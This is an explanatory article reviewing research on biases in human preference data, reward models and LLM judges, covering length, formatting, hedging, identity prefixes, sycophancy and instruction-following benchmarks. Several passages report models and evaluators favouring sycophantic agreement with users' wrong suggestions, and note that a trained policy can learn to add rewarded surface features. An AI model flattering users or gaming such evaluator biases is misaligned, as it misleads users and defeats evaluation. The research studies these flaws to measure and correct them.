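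The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because the preference there was stronger for the invalid claims. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own messages and may enjoy agreement more when the opinion is their own, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only played the part of a user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

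These gaps are raw counts, so they may partly reflect other features, such as length or a friendly tone. But they make it hard to argue that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues that found significantly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets, though the differences were small.

### Letting an algorithm find the features

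In all of these studies, the researchers chose in advance which features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find them instead. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then used the differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features, here an average of four out of 32 per pair. The limit pushes each feature to capture one difference that recurs across many pairs.

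The features start out as unnamed numbers. To name one, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and had it describe how the answers differed. A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded the description if the results didn't correlate with the feature. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant because Singhal and colleagues had already documented a preference for length in many datasets.

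Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Using only about four features per pair, their method achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset had explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

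| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
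| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over mindset advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The formatting result fits the label counts from Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which answers with lists tended to win. LMArena's operators now also publish rankings adjusted for style.

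Preferences for confidence and voice differ across datasets. Definitive answers did better on Reddit but worse in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Hedging hurt in HH-RLHF. Jokes and slang did well on Reddit, but annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. So people don't always reward confidence, as Hosking and colleagues' results would suggest they do, and they don't all prefer the same persona.

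Developers often mix such datasets to train a single reward model, which creates the hidden-context problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues described. A joke could then earn credit in an answer to a serious question because Reddit users liked jokes in threads where they fitted. In the case of refusals, Movva and colleagues raised safety performance by 37%, without lowering general performance, by relabelling harmful examples in the LMArena data used for training.

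A dataset can show preferences only about traits that differ between the answers being compared. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled from 21 models, which produced differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, so the answers differed more in their topics and recommendations. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring such traits, found that bold and italics were relevant in 60% of comparisons in arena data but only 2% in PRISM. PRISM therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its annotators like bold type, just as pairs of equal length provided no evidence about length in the worked example.

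Movva and colleagues also tried including the prompt in the embeddings, but this did not improve their predictions of what people chose. They suggest that the answers often reveal what the prompt asked for, since an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states the budget. Embeddings may also capture poorly whether an answer fits its prompt. Either way, the result is another sign that a model can learn to predict human choices reasonably well without checking the answer against the instruction.

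### Is it a mistake to prefer longer answers?

Researchers disagree about why raters prefer longer answers. Some consider it a rating error, in which people take length as a sign of thoroughness without checking whether the extra words add anything. Others think longer answers usually contain more of what people want to know.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, defend the second view. They model the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as judged by an evaluator $e$, as

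$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. On this account, an evaluator that prefers longer answers is responding to the information in them.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in different ways and compared them with its normal answers. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but had no added information, lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost too. When the researchers varied only how much GPT-4 was asked to cover, detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones.

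This is good evidence that the evaluator doesn't simply count words. But the evaluator was also GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show what people prefer. In one example from Hu and colleagues, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the wordier answer and people chose the more concise one. The measure of information, conditional entropy, is also imperfect because it reflects how unpredictable the text is, and a surprising detail can be useless to the person who asked.

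The human data partly support both views. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive, and then fell. That fits the information view, since raters apparently stopped rewarding length when it added nothing new. But raters often missed repetition when the writing sounded expert. Crowdworkers marked 1.2% of the assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For the technical answers, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. The gap was much smaller for answers written with no hidden instruction, at 3.2% and 5.1%. The researchers' figures again come from only about 60 answers per condition, but they suggest that people can miss padding when it sounds knowledgeable, as the rating-error view would predict.

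Treating every preference for length as an error can cause new errors. *One Bias After Another* tested recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers. On school mathematics problems, several of these models had become less likely to choose a correct answer when it was long.

Whether a preference for length is an error therefore depends on the instruction. If the user asks for an explanation and sets no limit, choosing the more informative answer is reasonable, and only a preference for padding is a mistake. If the user asks for one sentence, a rater who chooses a 300-word answer has misjudged instruction-following, however informative the answer is. Hu and colleagues' formula has no separate term for breaking a length limit, and counting it as a loss of desirability would conflict with their definition of desirability as independent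 of length.

Average preferences for length can't show how often raters choose an answer that breaks such a limit. Suppose 5% of prompts set a limit that the longer answer breaks, and the longer answer wins 65% of the time on all other prompts. The longer answer then wins 62% of the time overall if raters enforce every limit, and 65% if they ignore every limit. Both figures would look like a mild preference for length, even though the raters behave in opposite ways on the prompts with limits. Researchers would have to measure the length effect on those prompts separately, and none of these studies reports that figure.

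### From human choices to the evaluator's score

As with the counts for lists, human choices alone do not show whether a feature that predicts them also caused them. Raters may value the feature for itself, for example because lists are easier to read. Training a reward model to ignore lists would then go against what raters want, unless the user had asked for plain prose.

Language models also did most of the coding. If GPT-4 tends to see longer answers as more truthful, some of the effect of length will appear in Sharma and colleagues' analysis as an effect of truthfulness. They got similar results when Claude 2 did the coding, but Claude 2 could share GPT-4's bias.

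Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused people's choices. This does not determine how strongly the model then relies on the feature. In the worked example, length received the largest weight even though the labelers never rewarded it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. On average, people choosing between the original and rewritten answers mildly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model judging the same kind of pairs tended to favour them (+0.36).

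## Matched-pair tests: changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

Bharadwaj and colleagues got these two correlations from matched pairs, each made up of two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. If an evaluator scores the version with lists higher and the two are otherwise the same, the lists must have caused the difference. Preference records can't show this.

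The correlation between length and score across ordinary answers can have the wrong sign. *One Bias After Another* measured how scores vary with length on RewardBench 2, a widely used test set for reward models. Four recent reward models gave longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but the same models marked down long correct answers to mathematics problems. The longer answers in RewardBench 2 may have been better for other reasons, or may have belonged to questions on which every answer scored high.

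### Why researchers rewrite each answer twice

Matched pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers have a language model write them. To test for length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. Language models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so GPT-4o may also smooth a clumsy sentence or insert phrases it uses often. If the evaluator rewards any of these side effects, the measured effect of length will include that reward.

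*RATE* (Reber et al., 2024), short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, deals with this by adding a second rewrite. The language model first lengthens the answer, then shortens that longer version. The researchers compare the two rewrites without using the original.

Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on length but rises by 0.5 for polished prose. An unpolished answer scores 2.0. A language model rewrites it to be longer, but the rewrite is also more polished and scores 2.5, so length appears to add 0.5. When the language model shortens that rewrite, the result is still polished and also scores 2.5. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that length has no effect on the score.

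The side effects cancel only if both versions have them to the same degree, but one version has been through the language model twice. There is no perfect rewrite to check this against. *RATE* acknowledges that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective, but reports that it was fairly easy in practice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) located the words that most affected an answer's score, had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeated this until the reward model's choice flipped. Ordinary rewriting doesn't search for such words, but it could still change some of them by accident.

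### Five exaggerated features

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of their five features. The questions for length, lists and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as the view that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse than a specific one.

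Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two versions of each answer, as did three people per pair. The researchers then calculated two rates. Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from that of the human majority. If $\Delta s_i$ is the exaggerated version's lead in score in pair $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 when most people preferred that version and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ pairs

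$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

Ideally, an evaluator's skew matches people's, which need not be 50%. If people prefer the version with lists in 80% of pairs, a good evaluator should too. But matching people's skew is not enough, because an evaluator and a group of people could each choose the exaggerated version in half of the pairs and still disagree on every pair.

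| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%. It was lowest for lists, at about 15% (12.6% elsewhere in the paper), because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, so the models matched the human majority no better than chance. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time.

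The reward models were close to neutral on jargon, and they disagreed with people so often mainly because people disliked it. In the training data, though, labelers had slightly favoured jargon, possibly because it tended to come with better content there. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. This could also explain why people's preference for lists was stronger in the matched pairs than in the training data, where it was 65.5%.

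The paper describes the five features as nearly three times more predictive of the reward model's choices than of people's. This compares the sizes of the two correlations but not their signs, which are opposite. People did favour lists, an exception that the averages don't show.

The LLM judges chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. Their choices also differed from people's on length and especially on vagueness. The judges received no criteria for choosing the better answer, so a judge with detailed instructions might do better. Developers have since replaced all three judge models with newer ones.

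### How reliable the human comparison is

The human votes in this study were noisy. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three people made the same choice and as 2/3 when only two did. Three people choosing between the two responses at random would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement was no better than chance for length (71.9%) and sycophancy (74.1%). It was higher for jargon (77.3%), lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), but the researchers judged vagueness themselves, knowing what they were testing.

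Noise of this kind inflates miscalibration. If 60% of people would prefer the shorter version of an answer, a majority of three voters will prefer the longer one 35% of the time. An evaluator that always agreed with the 60% would then have a miscalibration of 35% without any bias, so part of the 39.4% is probably noise in the human votes. The difference in skew is more robust, because random votes would pull people's 33.7% for length towards 50% and make their gap with the reward models look smaller than it is.

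The samples were also small, at 100 pairs, so a single rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the reward models' 60.1% for length is barely distinguishable from no preference. Testing four reward models instead of one adds less evidence than it seems to, because all four learned from the same collection of preference pairs.

The rewrites also changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's sample pair for length, only the long version mentions cortisol and recommends exercising for at least 30 minutes a day. The sample vague answer is a series of labelled points, so a reward model that preferred it might have been responding to the structure. The appendix also prints the same prompt for removing lists as for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, because with that prompt both versions would have kept their lists, and a preference as strong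 as 89.5% would be hard to explain.

### Newer reward models that penalise length

The length test in *One Bias After Another* uses questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't need human votes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, attempted each problem in a set of school mathematics problems 100 times. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

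The researchers tested five reward models. One, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, is built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model. The other four are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Three come from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and their names include the language model each is built on. The last two columns of the table are for tests described below.

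| Reward model | Chose the correct answer at normal length | Chose it when expanded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged (points) | Sided with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
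| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

The DeBERTa model has the usual bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time when that one was also much longer. The curated training data behind the four newer models overcorrected for this bias and left them biased against longer answers. The AllenAI model chose the wrong answer 44% of the time when the correct one was long, compared with 19% when the correct one was short.

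The researchers rewrote the correct solutions only once, so the long versions carry side effects of rewriting that the incorrect solutions don't. A small model that pads a solution to nearly three times its length may also add a confusing or mistaken step, which a reward model should penalize. But this can hardly explain the whole pattern, because the drop ranged from 7.5 to 25 points across models that scored the same solutions.

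These results don't contradict the 60.1% skew towards longer answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Their reward models were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and scored answers to open questions, where extra length may be more welcome than in a mathematical solution. A developer can't assume that a reward model favours length, or that correcting for length bias will help.

### Hedged answers and wrong suggestions

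To test for confidence, the researchers used templates instead of rewrites. One version stated the answer directly, and the other began by saying that the writer was not entirely sure. The pairs are unusually well controlled because the two versions differ only in one fixed phrase. The questions came from four collections covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

A reward model competent in the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five reward models departed from this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, the four newer models ranked a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one in 53% to 75% of cases.

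They also usually preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one, which rewards confidence when it is most harmful. On one of the four collections, however, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version 63% of the time. The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question itself. On the mathematics questions, the newer models preferred the direct version of the correct answer more than 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked that answer first on their own.

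In a related test, the researchers added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to each correct answer and checked which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a reward model would prefer high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five and practically zero for the DeBERTa model.

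These results resemble those of Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers. But those crowdworkers misjudged whether answers contained errors. In these tests, a phrase with no information about the subject often outweighed the correctness of an answer that the reward model would otherwise have identified as correct. Since the tests only put a single hedging phrase in front of bare answers, they provide little evidence about how reward models score a careful explanation that marks one claim as uncertain.

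The sycophancy test kept the answers fixed and added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. It used only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer in about 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. This test is stricter than one for an agreeable tone, because a model fails only by scoring a false answer above the correct one it had previously ranked first.

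The 63% for the DeBERTa model probably overstates its tendency to follow the user. When the user suggested the correct answer, which the model had already ranked first, the model still ranked it first only 60% of the time. Adding any sentence seems to have disrupted its scores. The newer models kept the correct answer first in 84% to more than 99% of such cases, so their results are better evidence of a tendency to follow the user.

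Following the user's suggestion sometimes helps. On questions that the AllenAI model got wrong without a suggestion, a correct one led it to the right answer in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the collection. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, which was the hardest to mislead, the range was 35% to 57%. A reward model that never changed its ranking in response to a suggestion would avoid sycophancy, but it would also ignore correct suggestions.

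Reward models were also sensitive to irrelevant changes in the question. When the prompt listed the possible answers, their accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 4 to 37 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

### Rewards for sounding like a particular language model

Language models, like personas, have recognisable writing styles. *One Bias After Another* tested whether reward models favour the styles of particular language models.

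The researchers took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written in response to real users' prompts. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability per byte that the model assigned to each answer, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. They then correlated this value with each reward model's score.

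The average absolute correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. From this, the researchers estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers on average, and with 4% to 16% for the most affected styles.

All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The DeBERTa model gave higher rewards to the style of Llama 2, an older model, while the three Skywork models gave it lower ones. The reward models showed little sign of preferring the style of the language model they were built on. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, had a correlation of 0.06 with its base model and 0.17 with Llama 3.1.

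The correlations could partly reflect quality because this was not a matched-pair test. Qwen2.5-7B is a more capable model than Llama 2, so answers that resemble its writing may be better. A matched-pair test would compare the score of one language model's answer with the score of another model's paraphrase of it. Without that comparison, these results are weaker evidence of a style bias than the length and hedging tests are of length and hedging biases.

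### Statements about who is writing or asking

A persona can also include a stated identity. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) placed short statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" before otherwise identical answers. They trained their own reward models on public preference data, mostly from Reddit, where upvotes showed which reply people preferred.

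The main case study used a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal advice forum. The model preferred an answer beginning "I am a woman" to the same answer without a prefix in 98.8% of cases. "I am a man" also beat no prefix, in 93% of cases, so most of this effect came from having a personal statement at all. But the model still chose "I am a woman" over "I am a man" 90% of the time, and "I am black" over "I am white" 79% of the time.

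The researchers then added the statements to the start of answers that differed in quality. Without the statements, the reward model agreed with Reddit users on the better answer 79% of the time. Agreement fell to 61% when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman" and rose to 88% when only the better one did. It barely changed when both answers began with the same statement, so the statement did not stop the model from judging the content.

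The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit replies preferred text with a claim to be a woman over text with a claim to be a man, and preferred either to text with no such claim. Those trained on HH-RLHF, in which an AI assistant wrote the answers, preferred text with no identity claim and tended to rank "I am white" above "I am black". Identity claims may have raised scores from the Reddit models and lowered them from the HH-RLHF models because claiming to be a woman is plausible for a Reddit user but odd for an AI assistant.

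Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the biases were already in the language models they started from. Before training, those models differed. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the same Reddit data, they all converged on a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the preference data was the main source, although it doesn't show what in the data was responsible.

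The researchers acknowledge that the test is artificial, because chatbots don't normally open their answers this way. The reward models were also small by current standards and trained on narrow data. Dialect is a more natural marker of identity, and Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues that found reward models penalise African American Language.

Matched-pair tests can also change the stated identity of the person asking. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They used a policy developed with domain experts to label the pairs in which this difference should not affect the answer. For each prompt in those pairs, they generated 16 answers with a small language model, removed any that contained demographic references,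 and had a recent Skywork reward model score every remaining answer under both prompts.

Demir and colleagues found that the reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This alone would not distort training, which uses only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. But the increase was larger for answers that the language model had originally written for the white or male prompt. This does affect training, because the answers' relative scores then depend somewhat on who seems to be asking.

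None of these tests involved a persona that the user had requested. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to testing warmth when they instructed GPT-4o to write agreeable versions that validated the user's perspective and mirrored the user's language. But these rewrites don't separate warmth from agreement, since an answer can be friendly while correcting the user. Separating the two would require pairs in which the tone changes and the position stays the same.

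### How often such a preference decides a comparison

Skew measures how often an evaluator prefers the exaggerated version, regardless of how much higher it scores. A reward model that added only 0.01 point for a list would have a skew of 100%, but the list would change which answer it preferred only when the two scores were otherwise within 0.01 point of each other. *RATE* avoids this problem by estimating the average change in score. Interpreting that change also requires knowing how far apart ordinary answers' scores usually are.

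The two measures differed widely in the legal-advice experiment. When two answers were identical, the reward model preferred the one prefixed with "I am a woman" in 98.8% of comparisons, but adding the prefix to the worse of two different answers lowered accuracy by only 18 points. In most of the remaining cases, content affected the reward model's choice more than the prefix did. An 18-point loss is still serious, but someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the reward model ignored content altogether.

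The same is true of length. *One Bias After Another* also used a small language model to generate 64 solutions to each of several hundred mathematics problems, and scored them all with the reward models. Within each set of 64, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and +0.03), although these models lost up to 25 points of accuracy when the researchers expanded the correct solutions. This is most likely because 64 attempts by one model vary less in length than the 184-word and 477-word solutions in the matched pairs. The DeBERTa model's preference for length was still detectable, with a correlation of +0.30.

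An evaluator's preference for a feature can matter in training even if it rarely decides between existing answers, because the policy can learn to add the feature to every answer it writes. Matched pairs measure only the evaluator's sensitivity to the feature, and *RATE* notes that it is unclear how this sensitivity carries over to the behaviour of a model trained with that evaluator.

They also measure it under a fixed instruction. Bharadwaj and colleagues could treat extra length as spurious because none of their questions called for it, but this means that their test can't show whether an evaluator would respond correctly to a request for one sentence. To find out, one would score a short and a long answer under two prompts, one with the limit and one without, and calculate

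$$D = \big[r(x_{\text{limit}}, y_{\text{short}}) - r(x_{\text{limit}}, y_{\text{long}})\big] - \big[r(x_{\text{free}}, y_{\text{short}}) - r(x_{\text{free}}, y_{\text{long}})\big].$$

If $D$ is zero, the limit has no effect on how the evaluator compares the two answers. If $D$ is positive but the first bracket is negative, the limit shifts the comparison toward the answer that obeys it, but the evaluator still ranks the answer that breaks it higher. Demir and colleagues made essentially this comparison for race and gender, where $D$ should be zero. For a request such as "answer in one sentence", $D$ should be large enough to put the short answer ahead.

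## Benchmarks that test whether evaluators notice a broken instruction

To test whether an evaluator enforces a request such as "answer in one sentence", researchers use pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other breaks it. In some benchmarks, the answer that breaks the instruction looks better, for example because it is longer or better written. In others, both answers have about the same style, so the evaluator has little basis for choosing between them except the instruction.

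The table shows how often four simple types of evaluator would pick the right answer in each case.

| What the evaluator does | Accuracy when the wrong answer looks better | Accuracy when both look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces the instruction and ignores style | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Notices the broken instruction but gives style more weight | Well below 50% | Near 100% |
| Rewards style and ignores the instruction | Well below 50% | About 50% |
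| Ignores both | About 50% | About 50% |

An evaluator is rewarding style instead of instruction-following only if it scores well below 50% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

### Wrong answers that look better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers. In earlier test sets, people agreed on the better answer only about 65% of the time, so an evaluator's score depended partly on the labelers' tastes. Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer clearly followed the instruction better. Two researchers who had not assembled the pairs judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 94%.

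The researchers took 100 of the pairs from existing preference data and designed the other 319, the adversarial set, to mislead evaluators. For the largest adversarial group, they started with an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one that asked for something different. The correct answer was a weak language model's response to the original instruction. The wrong answer was a response to the other instruction from a stronger model or a person, so it was likely to be better written but answered the wrong request. For the remaining groups, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or the misleading answer, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand.

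They then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each pair in both orders, and discarded the pairs for which most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked and edited the rest themselves. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the adversarial pairs, in which the user asks for an animal that people commonly keep as a pet. One answer is a short sentence about dogs, and the other is "Dogs, cats, and fish." The first is correct because the user asked for one animal, although the second contains more information.

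| Evaluator | Accuracy on natural pairs | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three early models trained on preference data | 64–70% | 31–38% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4 with written rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 with rules, explaining its reasoning first | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4 with rules, its own criteria and its own reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |

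The early preference-trained models did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs. If they had only missed the broken instruction, they would have scored about 50%, so something in the wrong answers must have raised those answers' scores. The selection of pairs doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers had filtered the pairs against ChatGPT, not these models. Style may not be the only cause, since many of the wrong answers came from stronger writers, and the models may have been partly rewarding real quality in an answer to the wrong question.

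The rules, which included putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised GPT-4's accuracy by almost eight points. This suggests that GPT-4 could already detect some of the violations but had given them too little weight. Asking it to reason before deciding made it less accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that its written reasoning often favoured the superficially better answer even more strongly.

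Liu, Shi and colleagues tested 38 language models as judges on LLMBar and two other datasets. They also examined the mistakes of one judge, Llama-3-70B, which scored 72.7% on the adversarial pairs. It repeatedly made an error they call surface-level deception, favouring answers that sounded more positive or had a more structured layout, such as a numbered list, over plainer answers that did the task better. Similarly, in matched-pair tests in *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time.

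Llama-3-70B also overlooked details that the user had mentioned without emphasis, and it made mistakes about length, either miscounting letters or preferring answers that went over a limit. When it miscounted, it failed to detect the violation, but when it preferred an overlong answer, it may have noticed the violation and given it too little weight. The researchers' examples show that surface-level deception happens, but they don't report how often each error occurred, so we can't tell how much of the error rate it explains.

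Scores on LLMBar have risen a great deal since 2023. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.7% on the adversarial pairs for Gemini-3-Flash and 88.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model. It describes LLMBar and RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation, meaning that scores are becoming too high to separate good evaluators from better ones.

OpenAI's o1-mini had already reached 88.6% on LLMBar's adversarial set in 2024, where human agreement is 95%. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement. Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4% on it, the best of the evaluators that Wen and colleagues list. Each prompt comes with four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

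### The same mistake in three styles

LLMBar's wrong answers differ from the right ones in many ways. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls style more closely. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer has the richer style in another three, and the wrong answer has it in the remaining three.

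One example explains Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A 2024 reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer, which calls this quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

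The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 74.7% of comparisons when the styles matched, 89.0% when the right answer had the richer style and 46.6% when the wrong answer did. In log-odds, the scale of the weights in the earlier worked example, 74.7% is 1.08. The richer style added about 1.0 to this when the right answer had it and subtracted about 1.2 when the wrong answer did, so style counted, very roughly, as much as correctness.

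On mathematics and code, the same model chose the right answer only about 30% of the time when the wrong answer had the richer style. This could partly be reasonable caution, because a condensed solution shows fewer of the steps that would let an evaluator trust it.

A high score on these hard comparisons doesn't prove good judgement either. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model used as an evaluator, had the highest score of the 20 models listed, at 69.4%, but it scored only 57.5% when the right answer had the richer style. Like the reward models that marked down long mathematics solutions, it seems to have had the reverse of the usual bias, preferring plainer answers, which helped it on the hard comparisons.

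These scores are from 2024, but researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026). RM-Bench also tests for factual errors, faulty mathematics and code, and unsafe or needlessly cautious answers. It is good evidence that style can outweigh substance, but only indirect evidence about instruction-following, because none of its pairs depends on a limit or format the user asked for.

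### Answers that differ only in what they obey

IF-RewardBench is instead designed to remove differences in style. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, such as a word limit, a required format or a role to play. Some constraints come from earlier turns of a conversation, and others from a system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a chatbot how to behave with all its users.

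Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 answers. All answers to a given instruction came from the same model, so they tend to be similar in style and general quality. Two annotators marked which constraints each answer satisfied, except for constraints that a program could check.

One answer counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. Suppose a user asks for one sentence, in pirate speech, that mentions the Moon. An answer that meets all three constraints is better than one that only leaves out the Moon. But if one answer leaves out the Moon and another isn't in pirate speech, the benchmark doesn't rank them, because that would require deciding which constraint matters more.

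Reviewers then removed pairs whose answers differed significantly in style or writing quality, or in which the worse answer was better in these respects. They kept 71.2% of the pairs. The better answer was longer in 49.35% of these, so a preference for length would neither help nor hurt an evaluator.

The benchmark scores evaluators with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. If $N_+$ is the number of pairs that the evaluator orders in the same way as the annotators, and $N_-$ is the number it orders the other way round, then, without ties,

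$$\tau = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N_+ + N_-}.$$

A tau of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. An evaluator that gets eight pairs right and two wrong has a tau of 0.6. Wen and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties. If there are no ties, adding 1 to tau and dividing by 2 gives the share of pairs in the right order.

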